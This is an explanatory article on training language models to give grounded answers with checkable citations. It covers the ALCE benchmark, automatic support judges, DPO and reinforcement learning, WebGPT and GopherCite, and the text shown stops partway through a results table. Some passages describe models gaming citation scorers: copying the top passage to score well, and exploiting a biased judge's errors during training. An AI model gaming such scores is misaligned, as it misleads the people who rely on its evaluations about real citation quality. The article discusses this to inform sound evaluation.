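# Training language models to give grounded answers with citations that can be checked

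## What a grounded answer with citations is and how it is produced

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from among likely continuations of the text so far. The text reads smoothly but can contain statements that are false or that no source backs, which researchers call hallucination. One remedy is to give the model documents along with the question and have it write its answer from them, marking each statement with the document that backs it. Bing Chat and Perplexity, two commercial search assistants, adopted this approach early, and research on it grew quickly. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on the subject, 96 of them from 2024, and found no settled vocabulary. Researchers wrote of citing in 75% of the papers, of attributing in 62% and of quoting in 13%, and some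 used several of these words for the same work.

### The task

Most later work uses the task definition from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). A system receives a question $q$ and a collection $D$ of source passages to answer from, usually found by a search. It returns an answer made of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each a sentence or clause that makes a factual claim. Each statement $s_i$ cites a set of passages $C_i \subseteq D$. A citation is the marker that links a statement to one of these passages.

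The definition leaves some choices open. Gao and colleagues treated each sentence of an answer as one statement and allowed at most three citations per statement. They also split their documents into 100-word passages, because short passages are easier for a person to check than whole web pages and more of them fit into a model's input. They assumed that almost every sentence a model writes needs a citation. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, objected that common knowledge ("Humans can walk but cannot fly") and sentences that only announce what comes next don't need one.

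An invented example shows what can go right and wrong. Someone asks about the history of the Kelda Bridge, and a search finds five passages:

1. The Kelda Bridge opened to traffic in June 1932.
2. Market boats moor just below the Kelda Bridge.
3. Ada Holm designed the Kelda Bridge.
4. Ada Holm trained as an engineer in Oslo.
5. The Kelda Bridge was a long bridge for its time.

The model answers: "It opened in 1932 [1][2]. Its designer, Ada Holm, trained in Oslo [3][4]. It was the longest in the country [5]."

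A passage supports a statement if someone who read only that passage could conclude that the statement is true. Several passages can also support a statement together. Passage 1 supports the opening date. Passage 2 mentions the bridge but doesn't help establish the date, so citing it is unnecessary. Passages 3 and 4 support the statement about Holm only together, because one doesn't mention Oslo and the other doesn't mention the bridge. Passage 5 doesn't support the claim about the longest bridge, because a long bridge isn't necessarily the longest. An answer is grounded if the source passages support its statements. This answer isn't fully grounded, because the passages don't support its last sentence.

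Support and truth are different things, though they are easy to confuse. The Kelda Bridge may have been the longest in the country, in which case the statement is true but unsupported. If passage 1 has the year wrong, the opening date is supported but false. Support also doesn't show how the model arrived at a statement. The model may have learned the year 1932 during its original training, written it from memory, and cited passage 1 because it happened to fit, and a reader could not tell this from the citation.

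### What citations are for

Citations let readers check an answer for themselves. They also make it easier to train a model from human judgments, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explained in *WebGPT*, which describes a model trained to answer questions by browsing the web. Raters must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and judging whether an arbitrary claim is true can take expertise and hours of research. It is much easier to judge how well a few passages support the claim. An unambiguous procedure for this is also easier to write, so different raters agree more often and the trainers need fewer ratings.

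Nakano and colleagues called references "far from a panacea". A rater who sees only the references a model has collected cannot see the ones it passed over, so training on these ratings rewards the model for picking whatever raters will find convincing. The source may also be unreliable. When asked whether dreaming and making a wish will bring success, their model replied that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought, and quoted a web page in support. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead readers to trust it too much.

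### Three routes to citations

The simplest method is to prompt an existing model, which means putting instructions in its input without changing the model itself. Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's ChatGPT the five best passages for each question, an instruction to cite them, and two worked examples. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that the model had to answer from Wikipedia, the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of its statements. With the same kind of prompt, the figure for LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, was 10.6%.

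Another method is to add citations after the answer is written. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used a search program to find and cite the best-matching passage for each statement. The answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as with the previous method (38.3% against 40.4%), but the citations supported only 26.7% of the statements. A model writing from memory doesn't base its claims on any particular passage, so even the closest match often doesn't fully support them.

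In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) instead recommended adding citations after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses. They compared the more elaborate methods of each kind, working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model. On Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the method that cited afterwards produced 75% of the citations in the reference answers, compared with 37% for the method that cited while writing. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the expected citations (27% against 74%).

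The two results conflict less than they appear to. The method that did well for Saxena and colleagues retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies each citation, whereas Gao and colleagues only matched finished sentences to passages. Saxena and colleagues also scored citations against a list of correct ones, which doesn't directly test whether the cited passage supports the sentence. Their comparison therefore measures differences in searching and checking as well as in timing, and they found that retrieval made the largest difference on both routes.

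The remaining method is to train the model to cite. Schreieder and colleagues found that 45% of the studies they surveyed used some form of training, most often supervised fine-tuning, while the majority relied on prompting. Training can greatly improve a weak model's citations. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports results on ASQA using citation F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of statements that are fully supported with the share of citations that contribute to that support. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B scored 17.6 when prompted and 65.6 after plain supervised fine-tuning, close to the 71.2 of a prompted ChatGPT.

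Stronger models gain less, and they can lose. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on WebGLM-QA, a set of questions with cited answers, and tested them on other questions as well:

| Model | ASQA, prompted | ASQA, fine-tuned | ELI5, prompted | ELI5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.8 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.4 | 54.1 | 42.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.1 | 55.7 | 44.7 | 50.6 |
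| Qwen2-7B | 57.2 | 50.1 | 38.3 | 48.4 |

The figures are citation F1, and ELI5 is a set of "how" and "why" questions from the forum Reddit. Fine-tuning improved all six models on ELI5 but made the four newer ones worse on ASQA, mainly because they attached more citations that contributed nothing. Qian and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuned models generalise poorly therefore fits the ASQA results but not the ELI5 ones. When prompted, Llama-3-8B cited far better than Llama-2-7B, and Qian and colleagues suspect that developers had begun to train their models for this kind of task. If so, the routes overlap, because prompting a recent model to cite relies on training its developer has already done.

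The routes can also be combined. Qian and colleagues had one model write a cited answer and trained another to correct the citations by adding missing ones and removing irrelevant ones, without changing the text.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the output its trainers want. For citations, each example consists of a question $q$, passages $D$ and a good cited answer $y$, and training minimises

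$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid q_i, D_i),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer. Lowering this quantity means making each token of the answer more probable, given the tokens before it. A citation marker is a token like any other, so the model learns where to put markers in the same way that it learns where to put commas. The method needs many examples, and since people are slow and expensive at writing them, researchers often have a stronger model do it and filter the results. Errors remain. Qian and colleagues found that in WebGLM-QA, whose answers came from GPT-3, the citations fully supported only 74% of the statements.

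Preference optimisation learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. In the bridge example, "It was a long bridge for its time [5]" could be the chosen answer and "It was the longest in the country [5]" the rejected one. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains as minimising

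$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model it started from. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of an answer since this training began. The two models are identical at first, so $\Delta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $\Delta$, training can lower the probability of both answers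 as long as the rejected one drops further, a weakness Lambert discusses. DPO is attractive because it is simple. It works directly on a fixed set of pairs and needs no separate model to score answers.

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The score, or reward, can come from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. It can also come from an automatic check, for instance of whether the cited passages are the right ones. Pushed hard enough, a model will find outputs that score well and are useless. Gao and colleagues showed how easily this could happen with citations: an "answer" that merely copies out the top passage and cites it gets an almost perfect citation score. Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from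 the starting model. In Lambert's notation the reward becomes

$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the original score and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over answers that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically. An answer that the new model writes ten times as readily as the old one did adds $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to that average, so the penalty is heaviest on outputs that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

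Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model, scores them and keeps the best. As Lambert points out, it leaves the model unchanged, and the model has to write N answers every time it is asked a question. (Nakano and colleagues call this "rejection sampling", a name Lambert reserves for fine-tuning the model on the best answers.) Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one whose citations supported the largest share of its statements. On ASQA that share rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Some of the rise is automatic, because they selected and graded answers with the same measure, but human raters also found the citations better. The answers did not become more complete, as the share of expected facts they included went from 40.4% to 40.2%.

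### The usual order of training

Most recipes start with supervised examples of quoting or citing, then move to preferences or rewards. A model that rarely produces a well-formed citation is rarely rewarded for one, which leaves reinforcement learning little to reinforce. Nakano and colleagues used this order in 2021, and Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on quotes before applying DPO. Recent work with reinforcement learning keeps the same order. *REFACT* (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on reasoning with citations over very long inputs, then rewarded correct answers and citations that lead back to a source. *MCite-RL* (2026), in which citations point to regions of images, used supervised examples written by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning.

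Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *GenProve* how much each training stage contributes, which is rare. Their model has to name the exact source sentences behind each sentence of its answer and label each link as quotation, compression or inference. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 12,540 examples and then applied reinforcement learning on 5,256 more, with a reward that combined similarity to a reference answer with the correctness of the links. With prompting alone, the model scored 32.5 on an F1 measure of correct links. Fine-tuning raised this to 50.5, and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly further, to 51.2. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on the overall quality of the answer, which another language model rated at 2.62 out of 5 before that stage and 3.14 after it.

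The links improved only slightly because the reward balanced correct links against similarity to the reference answer. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only correct links, the F1 rose to 60.3, but the answers got worse. Their BLEU score, which measures how closely their wording matches the reference answers, fell from 42.2 to 24.6. When they rewarded only similarity to the reference answer, the F1 dropped to 24.7, below that of the untrained model.

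## When a source supports a statement and how citations are scored

### What support means

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined the standard of support that Gao and colleagues and others built on. They call a statement $s$ "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies passages $P$ with it and an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to $P$, $s$". The first sentence of the bridge answer passes if such a reader would agree that "According to passage 1, the Kelda Bridge opened in 1932." Raters must apply the test strictly, without adding their own assumptions. A statement fails if it omits important context, changes even a slight detail, or contains any unsupported part.

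The standard does not test whether a statement is true, because Rashkin and colleagues left the source's reliability to other measures. It also does not test citation faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on the cited passage.

A source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim by defining them as infinite sums. Nearly all the words match, so word overlap is a poor test of support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) raises the same concern about legal writing, where an automatic judge may accept a page that is on the right topic but doesn't back the specific proposition.

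### Hard cases

Some statements, like the one about Ada Holm's training, need more than one passage to support them. The definition allows this because $P$ can be a set, but both passages must refer to the same Ada Holm.

Other statements must be inferred from the source. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The passage supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the number 25 does not appear in it. In another example, the running times of three films add up to 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The reader must also know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical versions. Since readers differ in what they know, Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each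 answer in their experiments and used the majority view.

Sometimes a statement's subject is named only earlier in the answer, as in "It opened in 1932." Rashkin and colleagues therefore judge the statement's explicature, a paraphrase with the same meaning that makes sense on its own, such as "The Kelda Bridge opened in 1932." Their raters decided whether they understood the statement before they saw the source, because the source could have filled in a missing subject. Gao and colleagues' automatic scoring compares the sentence as written with the passage, so a passage about another bridge that opened in 1932 could pass as support.

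Negative and statistical claims are hard to support because the evidence for them is often spread out. Suppose the answer had claimed that the Kelda Bridge has never closed to traffic. Passages that don't mention a closure wouldn't support this. The claim would need a source that states it outright or a complete record of the bridge's closures. Similarly, "most of the country's bridges opened before 1940" needs a source that gives this statistic or a full list of bridges with their dates, and a short quote from the list would not be enough. The definition allows $P$ to be a whole table, but the reader then has to count the bridges. The last sentence of the bridge answer also makes a negative claim, because calling a bridge the longest in the country implies that no other is longer.

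### The ALCE benchmark

Gao and colleagues turned this standard into automatic scores in their benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). ALCE contains about 1,000 questions each from ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI. QAMPARI questions have lists as answers, such as the films in which the actress Gong Li appeared, and each item counts as a statement. The system searches 21 million passages from Wikipedia for ASQA and QAMPARI, and 899 million from the web for ELI5.

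ALCE scores the correctness of answers separately from their citations. For ASQA, a program checks whether the expected short answers appear word for word. For QAMPARI, it compares the answer, which is a list, with a reference list and gives full marks for recall once the answer contains five correct items. For ELI5, it checks how many of three claims from a reference answer are in the new answer. The correctness scores help catch shortcuts. For example, an answer that only copies the first two sentences of the top passage gets a low correctness score, even if its citations look good.

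The citation scores use a judge $\phi$, where $\phi(P, s) = 1$ if the judge finds that passages $P$ support statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. A statement $s_i$ with cited passages $C_i$ has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and $\phi(C_i, s_i) = 1$, and 0 otherwise. The judge reads all the cited passages together, so a statement can have a recall of 1 even if no single passage fully supports it.

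Citation precision is a score for each citation. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if

$$\phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1,$$

that is, if it doesn't support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement without it. A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Huang and colleagues combine the two into citation F1, their harmonic mean.

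In the bridge answer, the first two statements have a recall of 1 and the last has a recall of 0, so citation recall is 2/3. The citations score as follows:

| Citation | Supports its statement alone? | Do the statement's other citations suffice? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | Yes | No | 1 |
| [2] | No | Yes | 0 |
| [3] | No | No | 1 |
| [4] | No | No | 1 |
| [5] | No | There are none | 0 |

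Citation [2], to the passage about market boats, fails because passage 1 establishes the date without it. Neither [3] nor [4] supports its statement alone, but removing either one breaks the support, so both pass. Citation [5] fails because its statement has a recall of 0. Citation precision is therefore 3/5, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}}{\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 0.63.$$

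### Objections to the rules

The rules give no credit for partial support. "It was a long bridge, the longest in the country [5]" would score 0 even though passage 5 supports half of it. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale for a public comparison of question-answering systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). They gave 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

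Qian and colleagues object that ALCE penalises redundant citations too heavily. The problem arises when passages duplicate one part of the evidence. Suppose a sixth passage also named Ada Holm as the designer, and the second statement cited [3], [4] and [6]. Citation [3] would fail because [4] and [6] suffice without it, and [6] would fail because [3] and [4] suffice, although the statement needs either [3] or [6]. Their own example, two passages with the same information, doesn't show the problem, because ALCE never counts a passage as irrelevant if it supports the statement alone.

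Under Qian and colleagues' alternative, a citation counts as relevant if it completes the support when combined with some of the others, so [3] and [6] would both pass. The choice of rule greatly affects some models' scores. GPT-3.5's precision on ELI5 was 24.9% under ALCE's rule and 47.2% under theirs. But the choice of rule doesn't account for their finding that fine-tuning made newer models worse on ASQA, since those models' F1 fell under both sets of rules.

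They also changed recall so that it doesn't penalise sentences that need no citation. Their version leaves a sentence out of the average if it has no citation and the retrieved passages, taken together, don't support it. This exempts common knowledge, but also fabrication. If the model had written "It was the longest in the country" without citing anything, the sentence would drop out and recall would rise from 2/3 to 1.

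### How precise a citation should be

Citations differ in how much of the source they point to and in how much of the answer they cover. Commercial systems such as Bing Chat have cited whole web pages, so the reader has to find the relevant part. Many researchers have preferred to cite single sentences because these are quicker to check.

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this preference can lower citation quality. They asked four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, questions about long documents divided into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation F1 was lowest with blocks of one or two sentences, and in 12 of 16 comparisons it was highest with blocks of four or eight. For Llama-3.3-70B, on statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, F1 rose from 0.37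 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. The correctness of answers hardly changed.

One reason is that sentences in a source depend on each other, as sentences in an answer do. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model cited the sentence that names Alberic III but not the nearby sentences needed to establish the relationship in question. A block of several sentences keeps such sentences together.

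Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. A cited block counts towards precision if anything in it is relevant, so larger blocks pass more easily. Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias and still usually fell at the largest block size. That explains why the largest blocks aren't best, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from one sentence to eight is real. They also didn't measure how easily readers could check the citations. While labelling examples, they often had to read beyond a cited sentence to judge a claim, and with blocks of 16 or more sentences they had to search for the relevant part.

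A citation can also cover only part of a sentence, as in "It opened in 1932 [1] and Ada Holm designed it [3]." In *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, Cao and Wang (2024) built a dataset for this, called SCiFi, from 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Wikipedia suits this because 85% of the articles they sampled contain such citations. To score an answer, they split it into individual facts, match each fact with its citations and use an entailment model to check whether the citations support it. Fine-tuning on SCiFi made models cite parts of sentences more often, but it didn't reliably make the citations more accurate. With shortened source documents as input, the share of supported facts rose by 14.2 points for Llama-2-13B but by only 1.5 for Vicuna-7B.

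An exact quote is the easiest kind of evidence to verify, at least in part, because a program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the source. This rules out invented quotes. Someone still has to judge whether the quote supports the statement, and a quote can mislead without its context.

ReFInE, the dataset that Wei and colleagues built to train their model, also labels how the evidence supports the statement. Each link from an answer to a source sentence has one of three relations:

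- **Quotation**: the answer copies wording from the source, with at most minor grammatical changes.
- **Compression**: the answer condenses one or more source sentences and keeps their key information.
- **Inference**: the answer draws a conclusion that follows from the source but isn't stated there.

In the bridge answer, the link from the opening date to passage 1 would be labelled a quotation, and the link for George Harrison's age would be labelled an inference. Readers can use the label to judge how much checking to do. Wei and colleagues started from existing questions with long answers and had GPT-4o propose the links. Annotators removed malformed examples, and three experts then checked that the evidence was sufficient and the labels were correct. The dataset has 4,838 test examples in addition to the training examples.

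On ReFInE, a link counts as correct only if its document, sentence and relation all match the reference. Wei and colleagues' trained model had an F1 of 51.2 on this measure, but scored 92.4 when they counted only the documents. Inferences were the hardest. A language model rated the links from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.33 out of 5 for quotation and 0.19 for inference, and those from the trained model 4.43 and 1.40. The low inference scores are partly due to mislabelling, because a model that finds the right sentence but calls an inference a compression loses credit for the inference.

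### Automatic judges

Having people judge every citation is too slow and expensive, so $\phi$ is usually a model. It can be either an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, or a general language model instructed to judge support. An entailment model takes a premise (here, the passages) and a hypothesis (the statement) and outputs whether the premise implies the hypothesis. ALCE uses an 11-billion-parameter entailment model named after *TRUE* (2022), which compared methods for checking text against a source and found that large entailment models did well across many tasks.

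Researchers usually report how well a judge matches people as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of cases in which the judge and the people agree, and $c$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For ALCE's judge, Gao and colleagues measured 0.70 on recall and 0.53 on precision.

Recent studies differ on how closely language models agree with human raters. In Wang and colleagues' study, Alibaba's Qwen3-80B gave the same citation F1 as human raters for 81% of 200 statements, with a kappa of 0.71. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini on five classification tasks related to citations, measured against the majority view of three people. Leung and colleagues tested eight models on 624 claims with citations, many of which contained deliberate errors. Kappa for judging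 support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences between models were within statistical noise, so the expensive ones had no clear advantage. These kappas may be somewhat too high, because language models, including two of the eight tested, proposed the reference labels that a person then reviewed.

The TREC comparison is the largest of these tests. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. The two gave the same label (full, partial or no support) in 56% of cases. Agreement was 72% on another set of pairs, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before deciding, but some of that increase probably comes from people deferring to the label. GPT-4o was more lenient. It found no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. The two still ranked the competing systems in a similar order.

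The human labels contained mistakes too. Another person reread 537 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Assessors had missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and overlooked claims at the end of a sentence. Careful preparation helps people agree. The professional annotators for *CiteEval* (2025) reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, after three rounds of practice and revised guidelines.

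A judge can also be systematically strict or lenient, which matters more than its overall accuracy might suggest. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, where "faithfulness" means support, had five judges assess the same cited answers about scientific papers. The share of citations that the judges found unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 scientific claims with human labels, the judges differed as follows:

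| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for the task | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a research assistant | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating such systems | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

Much of this depends on the threshold each judge uses to call a claim supported. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa can give graded scores, and all three were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. GPT-4o was strict here but lenient at TREC, so strictness also depends on the material, the instructions and the choice of labels. Instructions alone can change how strict a judge is. *Is this Citation on Point?* reports that giving a model the cited page helped it find more bad legal citations, but also raised its rate of false alarms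 by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points.

Goo and colleagues suggest using human labels to set the score at or below which a citation gets a warning. The method takes $n$ citations that people have labelled unsupported and sorts them by the judge's score, from lowest to highest. The threshold is the $k$-th score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 labelled citations and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90, and a new unsupported citation gets a warning with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, and it doesn't limit how many good citations also get a warning.

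### Using the same judge for training and testing

A judge's errors do more damage when the judge also selects or rewards the answers that it later grades. The best-of-four experiment by Gao and colleagues shows this on a small scale. TRUE both selected and graded the answers, and people also graded a sample. On ASQA, choosing the best answer raised recall by 8.6 points according to TRUE (from 75.3% to 83.9%) but by only 4.6 points according to people (from 74.7% to 79.3%). On ELI5 the gap was smaller, with a gain of 10.2 points according to TRUE and 8.9 according to people. The highest-scoring answer is often good, but it is also more likely than the others to be one that the judge overrates.

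Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure far more often. Leung and colleagues point out that two judges with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions, and that training reinforces the judge's bias. A lenient judge rewards citations that look relevant but don't support the claim, while a strict one penalises good citations. If the strict judge rejects correct inferences, the model may learn to stay close to the wording of its sources. An imperfect judge can still be useful for training, because correct rewards may outweigh wrong ones. But if the same judge also scores the test, it repeats its errors, and the score can rise even if the citations don't improve.

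Testing with a different language model only partly solves this, because language models tend to make similar judgments. On the 537 disagreements from TREC, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B agreed with GPT-4o more than the person who reread them did. For pairs that the original assessors had labelled without help, the kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for Llama and 0.29 for that person. A sample of human labels is therefore a better check on a trained model than a second language model.

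## Learning to quote from human judgments

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) set the pattern for training models to cite. Both answer questions from web pages and quote them word for word as evidence. Both learned from human judgments of the answers together with the quotes.

### WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each step, the model receives a summary containing the question, part of the current page and its past actions, and replies with a command. It can search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back or stop browsing. It can also issue the command "Quote" followed by some text. If that text occurs on the current page, the browser stores it with the page's title and domain name. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it receives the question and the stored quotes, and writes its answer without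 further access to the pages.

GPT-3 did not know these commands, so people had to show it how to use them. Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, nearly all of them on ELI5 questions, and Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned the model to issue the same commands and write the same answers. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and about 16,000 of these comparisons went into training a reward model. It gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts that a rater will prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

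$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues tried two ways of using these scores. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning to those of the fine-tuned model 58% of the time. With best-of-64 sampling from the fine-tuned model, this rose to 68%, and combining the two methods added little. Best-of-64 sampling probably did better partly because browsing is unpredictable. The model visits many more pages in 64 attempts than in one, and the reward model can compare the results afterwards. Reinforcement learning is also more prone to exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

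Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally take a model past 50%, so Nakano and colleagues concluded that the human comparisons were essential. Raters also preferred the model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. But Nakano and colleagues removed the citations and quotes for that test, so it doesn't measure the quality of the evidence.

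### How references help raters

WebGPT collects references because raters find it easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues therefore had raters judge how trustworthy each source was and mark how well the quotes supported each claim in the answer, without requiring them to research the facts themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. When comparing two answers, raters were to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information.

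This procedure should also help raters agree. Two raters chose the same answer about 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues didn't report how often raters agree without references, so this figure doesn't show how much the references helped.

Even with references, each comparison took about ten minutes. Most of that work went unused, because the reward model learned only from the final verdict on which answer was better. Nakano and colleagues tried adding the raters' other judgments to its training, but this did not noticeably improve its predictions.

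### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, simplified the search and concentrated on the quote. Their system, GopherCite, uses Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged and gives the model long extracts from the resulting pages. The model then writes a single string containing a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page. Percent signs and brackets mark the start and end of each part so a program can separate them. Each answer has only one quote, so GopherCite can't combine evidence from two pages.

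Language models write from left to right, so the order of the parts matters. If $q$ is the question, $c$ the text from the search, $a$ the claim and $e$ the evidence (the title and quote), the probability of the whole output is

$$P(a, e \mid q, c) = P(a \mid q, c)\; P(e \mid a, q, c).$$

The model writes the claim after reading the pages but before choosing a quote. This order lets a user supply a claim and have the model look for evidence, but it also means the quote can't influence the claim. The model may have answered from memory and then found a passage that fits, which is called post-rationalisation. Menick and colleagues did not try to prevent this. WebGPT instead collects its quotes before it answers, as later quote-first methods do.

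GopherCite uses constrained sampling to keep quotes exact. The model can choose any token while it writes the claim, but once it opens a quote, a program blocks every token that would break the match with the source. In the earlier bridge example, a quote that has reached "The Kelda Bridge was a long" can continue only with "bridge", so the model can't change it to "the longest in the country". It can still leave out "for its time" by ending the quote early. Constrained sampling therefore guarantees that the words come from the source, but not that the quote represents the source fairly. Because the program was only a prototype, Menick and colleagues also penalized inexact, badly formatted or very short quotes during reinforcement learning.

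### Training GopherCite

WebGPT relied on people to write its first examples. Menick and colleagues instead prompted Gopher with a few worked examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and asked raters to pick out the good ones. Raters judged an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

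Answers that passed both tests became the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Menick and colleagues trained for only 60 steps, with 128 examples in each, to preserve the variety of the original model's answers. The model still learned the format, and on new questions it copied its quotes exactly about 75% of the time, even without constrained sampling.

Next, Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers. People had rated most of these pairs, but 5,817 came from the fact-checking collection FEVER. To give the model more training in judging evidence, the researchers automatically converted FEVER's claims into questions, each with a better and a worse answer. When they rated 50 of these pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

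The reward model receives the question, the claim and the quote, but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues chose this so that the model would base its scores on the same information a user has. As a result, it can't detect when the next sentence on the page contradicts the quote.

Finally, they used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for best-of-N sampling. They repeated the cycle of collecting ratings and retraining six times, starting with short factual questions and later adding ELI5.

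### Test results

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with short answers, and on 121 questions from ELI5. The table shows the percentage of answers that most raters found supported and plausible.

| Answers and evidence | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference answer and paragraph | 83.5 | – |
| FiD-DPR, an earlier question-answering system, with a retrieved passage | 58.3 | – |
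| Prompted Gopher, writing its own quotes | – | 20.7 |
| Prompted Gopher, with matching text added afterwards | – | 42.1 |
| GopherCite, supervised fine-tuning only, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| GopherCite, with reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
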